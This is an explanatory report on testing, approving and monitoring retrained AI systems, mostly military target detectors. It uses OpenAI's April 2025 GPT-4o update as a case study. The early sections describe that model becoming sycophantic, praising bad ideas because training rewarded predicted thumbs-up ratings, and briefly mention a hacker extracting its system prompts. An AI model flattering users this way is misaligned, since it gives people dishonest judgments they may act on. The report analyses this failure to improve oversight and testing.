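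An invented example shows how a useful signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If predicted thumbs-up counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If it counts for half, the flattering one wins by 0.70 to 0.60. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these signals, but it believes that the changes in this update together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

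The new version passed the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release. It generally did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it. But such comparisons are partly based on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn. The live comparison was therefore no more independent than a test of a detector on its own training images.

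None of the tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI relied on the favourable test results over these impressions and released the update.

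The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) attributes the withdrawal to widespread reports that the model had become overly agreeable.

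The company had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it, but users noticed. Unlike the people who searched Civil War portraits, they could recognise the change in a single answer, such as praise for an obviously bad idea, and show each other examples. ChatGPT also had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if only one in 100,000 had complained, the company would have received 5,000 complaints. Users would probably have taken much longer to notice a small loss of accuracy on tax questions.

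Some users tried to find out for themselves what had changed. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the withdrawal, and suggested that the differences could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, so some of the differences may have been part of the fix. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to list each update's known limitations.

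In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a new model, GPT-5. Many users objected, and the company soon made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. In April, users had complained about a new version's behaviour, but this time they wanted a familiar model back. Their complaints are evidence that the replacement disrupted habits, but not that the old model deserved more trust, because people may miss a model for the same agreeableness that leads them to give it a thumbs-up.

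### Who noticed, and who could go back

These cases differ in who first recognised a problem and in who could undo the change.

| Case | Who noticed | How soon | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert, 2020 | Nurses | Within four weeks of the first COVID-19 case | The hospital paused the alerts and later resumed them |
| Autopilot remedy, 2023 | The regulator | Within five months | Drivers could switch one optional part on or off |
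| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users and OpenAI | Within about two days of the full rollout | OpenAI restored the old version for everyone |
| GPT-4o replacement, August 2025 | Users | Almost at once | OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers |

Speed depended more on how visible the change was to the people affected than on how dangerous it was. Nurses could count their alerts and ChatGPT users could see the flattery in its replies, but a driver cannot tell that a warning should have come two seconds earlier. Nobody in these cases noticed a fall in accuracy just by using a system.

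The institution usually controlled whether users could return to an earlier version. Hospitals have more say than most, because they can decline a new version. Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that 95 healthcare organisations were using the second sepsis model in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first. But neither the nurses who receive the alerts nor the patients make that choice.

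Restoring an earlier version also helps only if the update caused the problem. OpenAI could fix the flattery by restoring the previous model, but Michigan had no earlier version that suited a hospital full of COVID-19 patients, so it had to stop the alerts. An institution that keeps the old version running in the background can check which situation it is in by testing both versions on the same recent cases. The update is probably at fault if the old version still does well on them, while conditions have probably changed if both do badly.

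## Testing and approving a system that keeps changing

An institution can find out whether an update did harm by running the old and new versions of the model side by side, if someone establishes the right answers for enough cases. The number needed depends on what the institution wants to claim, and it is often more than anyone can label between releases.

### How many trials one version needs

Suppose a commander will use a detector only if it fails on fewer than 1% of images. A tester picks images at random from the intended conditions, and the detector gets every one right. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would get *n* images in a row right with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability drops below 5% at 299 images, so about 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For other limits, dividing 3 by the maximum failure rate gives approximately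 the number of trials needed, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Good detectors often fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would process 300 images without an error only 22% of the time. The tester can allow one failure by using 473 images, or two by using 628, but must choose the number before testing starts. Developers weaken the result if they keep retesting a detector on new images until it passes. A detector that fails on exactly 1% of images has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five.

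The trials also apply only to the version tested. If a tester runs 100 failure-free trials on each of three successive versions, the newest could still have a failure rate of 3%. To combine the three results, the tester would have to assume that the updates left the failure rate unchanged, which is what needs testing. Project Maven's six retrainings in five days would have required 1,800 labelled images for testing, and those would have covered only one set of conditions.

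### Comparing a new version with the old one

A regression test checks whether a new version still does what the old one did. In ordinary software, developers can insist that every test passes. A retrained model nearly always gets wrong some cases that the old version got right, so the tester has to decide how large a loss matters and how many test cases are needed to detect it.

Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. If the two versions face separate random samples, each needs about

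7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800 cases

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. If both versions face the same cases, the tester can ignore those that both get right or both get wrong. When the versions differ on 6% of cases, the number needed is about

7.85 × (0.06 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 1,200 cases

Testing both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed by less when the versions' results differ more often. In Yan's ImageNet comparison, 12.8% of the images went from being classified correctly to incorrectly, or the reverse, after ordinary retraining. At that rate, the tester would need about 2,500 shared cases.

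A small test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that an update is harmless. With 300 cases run through both versions and 6% of answers differing, the tester would miss a two-point fall in accuracy about 70% of the time. It is safer for the tester to name the largest tolerable loss, say two points, and approve the update only if the results rule out a loss that large. With about 930 shared cases, a new version that is as accurate as the old one has an 80% chance of passing, and one that has lost the full two points has a 5% chance.

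This kind of test can miss a gradual decline. Detecting a drop of half a point takes about 19,000 shared cases, so a tester who compares each version only with the one before will probably miss it, and ten such drops add up to five points. Testers can catch the decline by keeping the version that officials originally approved and comparing every new one with that as well. Detecting a five-point loss takes fewer than 500 shared cases, even if the two versions differ on 15% of them.

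### Failures that an average hides

Overall accuracy can rise while a detector becomes much worse in one condition. These invented figures are for 1,200 images that both versions processed:

| Condition | Images | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 970 (97%) |
| Fog | 200 | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
| All images | 1,200 | 1,080 (90%) | 1,090 (90.8%) |

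Someone who looked only at the last row would approve the update. Performance in fog drops so much that about 80 foggy images per version would reveal it, even if each version were tested on different images. But the tester has to think of fog in advance, or read through the negative flips and notice what they have in common.

Smaller drops take more cases to detect. A tester needs about 12,000 shared cases to detect a two-point fall in each of ten conditions. Running ten separate tests also makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance of at least one. Making each test stricter brings this back to about 5% but requires 70% more cases.

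Combining conditions also multiplies the number of tests. Five terrains, four kinds of weather, three camera angles and two sensors make 120 combinations, and 300 failure-free trials in each would take 36,000 images for every version. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because models are sensitive to small changes in the input and developers change the systems rapidly, which makes it hard to generalise from any one test. Testers therefore have to choose the combinations where an error is most likely or would do the most harm, and commanders need to know which combinations were left out.

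### When a test set wears out

A test set loses value even if developers use it only to choose between finished models. Suppose they train 20 candidate models that are all 90% accurate, test them on the same 1,000 images and release the one with the highest score. If the candidates' errors are unrelated, the winner will score about 91.8% on average, and the extra 1.8 points are luck. Candidates usually fail on many of the same images, which makes the gain from luck smaller. But over several releases, developers may also learn what kinds of images the test contains and collect training data to match, which makes the score rise faster than accuracy in the field.

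A tester can slow this down by keeping the images secret and telling developers only whether a version passed. But then developers don't get the examples they need to correct its errors. A reasonable compromise is to give them some of the images the system got wrong after each test and replace those images with new ones.

If somebody has kept the old version, a tester can compare it with the new one by running both on images collected last week, so the comparison doesn't require old images. Old images are still useful for checking whether the new version has become less accurate in conditions that will return, such as winter.

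### Monitoring when the truth comes late or never

Conditions change after release, so someone has to keep checking the system. Suppose a detector was right 90% of the time at release, and analysts label ten randomly chosen images a day. With the same power and false-alarm rate as before, they would need about 86 labelled images, or nine days, to detect a fall to 80%. Detecting a fall to 88% would take about 1,850 images, or six months, and by then the developers may have replaced the model.

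In some fields, users can check a prediction only after a delay. The Veterans Affairs models, for example, predict what happens within 30 days of an operation. If a hospital received a new version every month, it would learn how each version had performed only after replacing it.

When the correct answers never arrive, monitoring has to rely on indirect signs, such as the number of detections per hour, the spread of the model's confidence and the share of its answers that operators override. The jump in sepsis alerts early in the pandemic was such a sign, although it did not show how many alerts were wrong. A detector that confidently mislabels a new kind of vehicle as a familiar one might not change any of these figures.

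Analysts can find missed vehicles by checking a random sample of the frames in which the detector found nothing. If an analyst checks 300 of 10,000 such frames and finds no missed vehicle, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 10,000 contain one. That still allows for almost 100 frames with a missed vehicle. If the detector found vehicles in only 100 other frames, it could be missing nearly half of the frames that contain vehicles. When targets are rare, the sample has to be much larger to be reassuring.

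Military use distorts the evidence further. Troops may photograph a site after striking it, but they are unlikely to return to one that the operator rejected, so mistaken rejections stay hidden. A force that controls the ground can park its own vehicles in known positions and count how many the detector finds, as exercise organisers can with practice targets. It can't do this behind enemy lines, where the detector may matter most.

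### What American guidance requires after retraining

In a 2023 study for the Air Force, the National Academies state that regression testing is required if developers retrain a model under operational conditions. They warn that performance can change significantly with every update, and that new data can lower it if the data are corrupted or an enemy has tampered with them. But they oppose putting AI through the Pentagon's requirements process for hardware, because they expect this to cause unnecessary delays. They want designers, testers and operators to work together continuously, under a senior official with authority over AI testing across the Air Force. The study's recommendations are not binding.

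The Pentagon's guidebook of February 2025 is also advisory. It recommends that test teams join a project early and keep evaluating the model as developers refine it. It also recommends supplementing trials with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for establishing how software behaves. The department called the guidebook an initial release and planned to add more on generative AI. It is unclear whether a later edition has replaced it. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to align all existing AI policy guidance with a new strategy, so a test team should check that the 2025 text is still current before relying on it.

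The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) is a binding policy on weapons. Its strictest rules apply to autonomous weapons, which can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*). Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they look for appropriate performance under realistic conditions, according to a summary on the department's website.

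The Department of Defense requires a modified weapon to go through both approvals again if it no longer fits what the officials approved. This can happen when its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially. The directive also calls for regression tests after later software changes, to check that critical safety features still work.

The word "substantially" leaves much to judgement. Retraining can change thousands of a model's answers without altering a line of its program, and the provision sets no threshold for how many changed answers make it a different algorithm. A series of small updates could make a weapon very different from the approved version without triggering a review, just as a tester can miss ten half-point losses. Comparing each update with the approved version would help here too.

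Most of the military systems described so far also do not need the senior review. Maven and the F-35's identification software don't select and engage targets by themselves, so retraining them would not require new approval from senior officials, even if their outputs changed a lot.

Outsiders can do little to check how the department applies these rules. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the secretary to report any waiver issued under the directive, with the reasons and expected duration, within 30 days of issuing it. But if an official decides that an update is too small to need a review, no waiver is issued, and Congress might never learn of the decision.

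In June 2026, President Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for revising the directive's definitions. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update since, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

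### The 30-day rule and the June memorandum

Hegseth's strategy, published by the Department of War (2026) on 9 January, concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems that AI companies sell. He directed the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with suppliers "that enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The rule requires models to be available for deployment by day 30, but not every unit has to switch by then. Hegseth also made this availability a primary criterion for buying models, which puts pressure on suppliers and testers. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the 30 days with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud.

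In the same memorandum, Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and he creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He tells the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. An office could do well on the first two measures even if each new model gave wrong answers to a fifth of the questions users had come to expect the system to answer correctly. Measuring the effect on missions might reveal these errors, but only if somebody traced failed missions back to the model.

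In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 5 June 2026), Trump demands both speed and testing. He wants national security staff to have the most advanced models "without delay", and he ordered changes to procurement to close the gap between what they and the public can use. He also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems, and wants each system to suit its intended use.

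The White House instructs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would rule out an unannounced change like the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. But how well it protects troops depends on the tests behind the approval. OpenAI approved that update after favourable tests, so a government official who had seen the same results might have approved it too.

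Officials had 90 days to revise the weapons directive and 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. This order is awkward because, if they kept to the schedule, they would have settled the rules on autonomous weapons a month before the test methods were due.

Commentators have read the memorandum in opposite ways, depending on what they compare it with. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) compares it with the Biden-era memorandum it replaced and describes a decisive shift towards adopting AI quickly. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious approach than the free hand the Trump administration had earlier given to technology companies. Both comparisons are fair, but neither shows how much testing a new model will get in practice.

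### Speed and unmapped limits

Hegseth's main argument is that military AI is a race in which moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not behave quite as intended. He wants the department to update systems faster than an enemy can adapt. Two cases support part of this argument. Developers retrained Maven overnight for Ukraine, and ground staff updated the F-35's data on the SA-20. In both cases, waiting for a long test would have left people with a version that everyone knew was failing.

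How long it is worth waiting to release an update depends on how bad the current version is, so a single deadline for all updates is unsuitable. Suppose an untested update has a 90% chance of being an improvement and a 10% chance of being right only half the time. If the current detector is right 70% of the time in a new theatre and a successful update would be right 85% of the time, releasing it at once gives an expected accuracy of 81.5%, much better than keeping the old version. If the current detector is right 90% of the time and a successful update would reach 91%, immediate release gives an expected accuracy of 86.9%, so it would be better to test first.

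The calculation also treats every error as equally harmful and leaves out what users know about the old version. The critics' strongest point is that an operator cannot work around the weaknesses of a new version if nobody has tested it separately by day and by night.

A week after the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that compressed testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the United States could lose access to bases in allied countries as a result. He added that this gives adversaries a reason to trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Opponents' ability to adapt is therefore a reason to test as well as to move quickly, since an enemy who finds a weakness first can exploit it until the next update. Gallego asks about risks in the letter but does not document any test that the department had cut short.

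A serious comparison within 30 days is possible for a limited set of tasks. Suppose the department wants to detect a two-point fall in each of ten tasks, with 1,200 shared cases per task. Graders would have to mark 24,000 answers across the two versions. At five minutes per answer, this would take 2,000 hours, or about a month for a dozen people. Hegseth's strategy aims to give three million staff access to frontier models, so the cost of a dozen graders is small. But earlier comparisons of language models found that successive versions often differ on far more than 6% of questions, so more cases would be needed. The staff will also use the model for many more than ten tasks.

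An institution can sometimes use the old and new versions together instead of waiting or switching completely. It can release the new version first where the old one has clearly failed, and keep the old one elsewhere while testing continues. It can also show users both versions' answers, as Lockheed Martin did in its F-35 test, although this takes attention that a pilot may not have.

### Approving changes in advance

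The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has another approach for medical devices, which is to approve some changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In guidance completed two years later, the agency asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, judge the result and deliver the update. If a change stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without seeking new clearance.

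A plan for a vehicle detector might allow developers to retrain it on new images of ten listed vehicle types, taken with the same camera over desert or farmland. The protocol could require the old and new versions to be tested on 1,200 images that the developers have never seen. It would set the largest acceptable drop in performance, overall and in each condition, and list the cases that the new version must get right, such as ambulances. A new version that failed would not be deployed. Adding a sensor or letting the system fire without a person's approval would fall outside the plan and need a full review.

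This would suit Maven's 90-day cycle in exercises, where developers have time to prepare and organisers know the right answers. It would also give "substantially" in the directive a practical meaning, because officials would decide beforehand which changes stay within the approval. At present, somebody has to decide this after the developers have done the work and while commanders are waiting for the result.

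The Pentagon has taken a small step towards this in its rules for weapons against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memorandum of 28 September 2026 forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, so some details may have changed. The rule saves repeated work, but it lacks the central feature of an FDA plan, an agreed test that shows whether a change has created new risk. An official can't judge that for a retrained model from a description of the change, because retraining can affect inputs that the change didn't involve. For example, Srivastava's mislabelled digits and letters worsened recognition of a capital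 "Z", even though the examples of that letter had not been altered.

War also brings changes that planners do not foresee. A plan written for desert and farmland would not have covered Ukrainian snow, and the developers would have needed a full review when speed mattered most. A medical device manufacturer can usually wait for such a review, because the approved version stays on the market and no adversary is adapting to defeat it. A military plan for retrained detectors would need an emergency route to approval. This could resemble the interim or time-limited approvals that the counter-drone memorandum allows when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.

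Frontier models fit the FDA's approach poorly because a plan has to describe specific changes, and a company that replaces its model with a newly built one may change everything at once. The buyer also may not know what data the company used. The department could still set the tests for each task in advance and approve each new model only for the tasks it passed. Staff could then use a new model to draft letters within 30 days but wait longer before using it to analyse intelligence.

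Someone independent would also have to run the tests. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer tests its own updates, but the agency can inspect its records, and hospitals and researchers can publish what they find in practice, as they did with Epic's sepsis model. A military plan would probably be secret, since an enemy could learn from it which conditions the testers had left out. Without outside scrutiny, trust in the results would depend heavily on having testers who hold their own test images and can refuse a release that commanders want. An emergency approval would need an end date, or a version that passed only a hurried test could become the standard for judging the next one.

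## What operators and commanders are told, and what they say they need

A test showing that an update made a detector worse in fog helps only if the people who use the detector in fog learn of the result and change what they do. Several surveys have measured what makes people trust military AI, and a few experiments have also measured whether people act on that trust.

### Trust and behaviour in an aircraft identification task

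Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple military task for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which a political science journal published in 2024. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's, practised five times with feedback, and then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

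Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using quiz questions, exposure to the subject and experience with software. People with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of switching after advice from the algorithm. This rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret the curve as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

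The top of the curve is uncertain, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. Switching also differs from over-reliance, because someone who switches to a right answer has used the advice well. A separate, more informative result is that among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

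The researchers also varied one sentence about testing, telling some participants that the algorithm had undergone extensive testing and training for these conditions and others that it was still in testing. The first description raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points. It had less effect on people who distrusted AI in general, so a favorable test report may mainly influence readers who already like the technology.

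*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the algorithm gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. A trust questionnaire would not have shown a commander this difference, because the two groups' average stated trust in AI was nearly the same, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the civilians on a scale from 0 to 1.

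Kahn and her co-authors also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading. They counted 516 trials for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any advice from the algorithm (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet who was already right. Such a cadet had no reason to switch answers but would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

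The paper credits the cadets' resistance to wrong advice partly to military education, which is possible but hard to establish. The civilians had taken part three years earlier and came from nine countries. They got 52% of the practice aircraft right, about chance, while the cadets got 77%. The gap in resistance to wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the aid had undergone extensive testing, but this made almost no difference to the civilians.

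### What senior officers say raises their trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. The services draw their future generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read nine short scenarios in which the Army adopts a new AI technology in a war against a peer adversary, and rated their trust in the technology from one to five. Lushenko varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, civilian casualties and regulation. Because each feature appeared in many combinations, Lushenko could separate their effects on trust.

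Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.59 for technology with moderate precision, 0.62 with substantial precision and 0.70 with maximum. The difference between the lowest and highest averages is a little under half a step on the original five-point scale. Officers also gave higher ratings when the technology served a non-lethal purpose such as collecting intelligence, when a person kept some control, and when international rules governed its use. Lushenko cites work by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers considered largely the same factors.

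All these averages are above the midpoint of the scale, although *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier commentary, reported that service members questioned the merits of working with AI in such a war. An officer can mildly trust a described technology and still doubt the general idea of working with AI in war.

The officers learned each technology's precision from the scenario, but in the field they would have to ask who measured it, in what conditions and on which version. The survey shows that officers value precision, but none of the nine features concerned retraining or the age of the test results, so it doesn't show whether they would notice an outdated figure. When Lushenko repeated a scenario, the answers agreed 87% of the time, so the ratings are fairly dependable as statements of opinion. However, the officers never had to accept or reject a system's output.

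An experiment summarised in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) observed the decisions of 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a close replica of a real targeting aid. They tended to rely on it too little, especially when a strike threatened many civilians, and explanations made them less reluctant to use it. Whether that was an improvement depends on how many of the recommendations they rejected were right. If a mistaken strike does far more harm than a missed one, an officer may sensibly reject a recommendation that is probably correct.

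### Two air defence systems and their crews

Doctrine and training also teach people how far to trust a system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the US Army managed Patriot and the US Navy managed Aegis, two very similar systems. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Crews can identify each radar track themselves, let the software identify threats but decide themselves whether to fire, or let the software fire unless somebody stops it.

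Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default for Patriot, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and neglected judgement. Crews also knew of Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units twice fired on coalition aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person's approval, and the person approved the wrong identification. The approval step gave little protection because crews had learned to react quickly and trust the machine.

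The Navy gave its crews more of the work of identifying tracks. Several qualified sailors take part, and they can identify a track by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment used to request an aircraft's identity might malfunction. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported it as military and descending.

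A handful of accidents 15 years apart cannot show which approach is safer. The manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it is not evidence of what the crew had learned. It does show that a crew could know exactly how the equipment fails and still fire on a friendly aircraft by following the manual. Its instructions are to send aircraft to look at a contact that gives no correct reply, but to assume that the contact is an enemy if time is short.

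*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the early versions of both systems as expert systems, which apply rules that people wrote. Neither system was a retrained neural network. A Patriot crew could at least study the rules, whereas the crew of a retrained detector has to rely on someone's account of what changed.

### Model cards, dataset descriptions and release notes

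Developers usually describe a system in one of three kinds of document. A dataset description, often called a datasheet, records where the training examples came from, who labelled them and what is missing. A model card covers one version of a model and describes its intended uses, test data, results for different groups or conditions, and known limits. Release notes list what changed between versions.

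Datasheets, model cards and release notes do not normally list the cases that a model got right before an update and gets wrong after it. A datasheet might record that developers added 6,000 desert images, but a reader could not tell from this that the detector had become worse in fog. The usual model card template has a field for how a version differs from earlier ones, and a reader who kept the old card could compare the scores, but this would show at most the net change in each condition. Release notes could include the number of right answers lost in the update, but the developer decides what goes into them and has a reason to emphasise improvements.

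There is little direct evidence of how operators use such documents. Tesla sent owners a written summary with its Autopilot remedy of December 2023 but required no training. Kahn and colleagues report that videos of drivers showed how easy the instructions were to ignore. They also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose new software could push the aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall. Boeing did not explain it well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed and 346 people died.

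Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond in a certain way if the software activated by mistake. The pilots responded differently on the two fatal flights and on an earlier one that narrowly avoided a crash. The software was not a retrained model, but the same problem could affect any update notice, because its writer also assumes a response, for example that operators will search foggy images more carefully. A few operators should try the notice with the new version before everyone else receives it.

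### A sample update notice

The notice below is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. It extends the earlier example of a detector that improved in clear weather and became much worse in fog.

| **ILLUSTRATION** | **Vehicle detector: version 7 replaces version 6** |
|---|---|
| What to do | Use version 7 in clear weather. In fog, switch to version 6 and search the whole image yourself. |
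| Data added | 6,000 labelled images of desert roads, all in clear weather. We removed no old images and changed no old labels. |
| Conditions tested | Desert and farmland by day, with the camera within 30 degrees of straight down. Both versions processed the same 1,200 images, which the developers had never seen. |
| Results in clear weather (1,000 images) | Version 7 is right on 97%. Version 6 was right on 92%. |
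| Results in fog (200 images) | Version 7 is right on 60%. Version 6 was right on 80%. |
| Right before, wrong now | 58 images: 10 in clear weather and 48 in fog. In 41 of the fog images, version 7 misses a vehicle at the edge of a road. We found no pattern in the other 17. |
| Wrong before, right now | 68 images: 60 in clear weather and 8 in fog. |
| Confidence scores | In clear weather, 91% of boxes with a score of 80% or more are correct. In fog, 66% are correct. |
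| Conditions not tested | Night, snow, towns, steeper camera angles and vehicles under camouflage nets. A high confidence score in these conditions is not evidence that a box is correct. |
| Returning to version 6 | The shift supervisor can select it under "Detector version". This takes about a minute and keeps all saved work. Tell the next shift which version is running. Version 6 will stay installed until the test team approves version 8. |
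| Questions and errors | Contact the test team. Report missed vehicles as well as false boxes. |

The notice leaves out overall accuracy because the slight rise in that figure would hide the drop in accuracy in fog. It puts the instruction first because many people will read no further, and because earlier experiments suggest that announcing an update can by itself raise trust. It describes the errors by what an operator can see, namely fog and road edges.

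The figure for fog comes from 200 images, so the true accuracy could easily be seven points higher or lower. The bigger weakness is that the list of untested conditions includes only those somebody thought of. If haze from burning crops causes the same errors as fog, an operator who follows the notice exactly will keep using version 7 in the haze.

### One box, or the whole picture

An operator looking at a single box needs to know how often boxes like it are correct, whether current conditions resemble those in testing, and how to check this one. A commander needs to know what all the operators together are likely to miss.

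Suppose there are 120 vehicles in a foggy valley. The detector draws 100 boxes, of which 70 contain a vehicle, and the operator examines every box and deletes the 30 false ones. The remaining boxes are correct, but her report omits 50 vehicles. A commander who hears that an operator has checked every detection may conclude that an unmarked road is empty. Only a test with known vehicles, or a separate search of the same images, could show the commander roughly how many vehicles were missed.

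The commander's decision also depends on what the detector is for. A detector that finds 70 of 120 vehicles may be useful for choosing where to send a patrol, but it is a poor basis for declaring a road safe. To authorise version 7, the commander needs results for the intended place, season and purpose, and should write those limits into the order. To restrict it, she needs limits that operators can recognise, such as fog. To suspend it, she needs to know how the unit would find vehicles without it and whether version 6 would do better. Setting a trigger for suspension in advance helps, because a commander in the middle of an operation will otherwise be tempted to wait for more evidence. For example, she could decide to suspend version 7 if it finds fewer than 80% of the vehicles in a weekly sample that people have searched by hand.

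Software such as the Maven Smart System already tailors information to the user's rank. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give examples of what such systems can offer at each level. An air defender could receive a list of possible airborne threats and the units able to intercept them, and an officer who directs artillery could receive suggestions about which unit should engage a target. The head of a combatant command, responsible for a whole region or function, could receive alerts about unusual enemy behaviour. People at each level also need information about the system itself.

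Commanders at the top level are especially likely to be misled by an update that nobody mentions. Suppose an old detector finds 60 of the 100 vehicles near a border and its replacement finds 80. The count rises by a third overnight although no vehicle has arrived, and software that looks for unusual patterns might report a build-up of forces. An operator who knew about the update could recognise the cause. A commander several levels above her sees only the trend on a chart, so the chart should mark the date of each new version.

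Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, and systems of this kind let users design their own displays. Some users may therefore never see a warning placed on the standard screen. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend sending teams with expertise in data and evaluation to the combatant commands. Few commanders will have time to read a model card, so these teams could also translate test results into limits that a commander can put in an order.

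### Whether operators should decide what is trustworthy

In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025), a former Army officer, argues that the Pentagon should make operators' trust the decisive standard for AI systems. He writes that engineers tend to define trustworthiness as technical security and lawyers tend to define it as accountability, while operators want equipment that is reliable, easy to use and able to survive on a battlefield. He wants Congress to require a formal assessment of operators' trust before an AI system enters production or use. He would test whether the system works with poor communications, reduces mental effort, connects easily to other equipment and fails gracefully.

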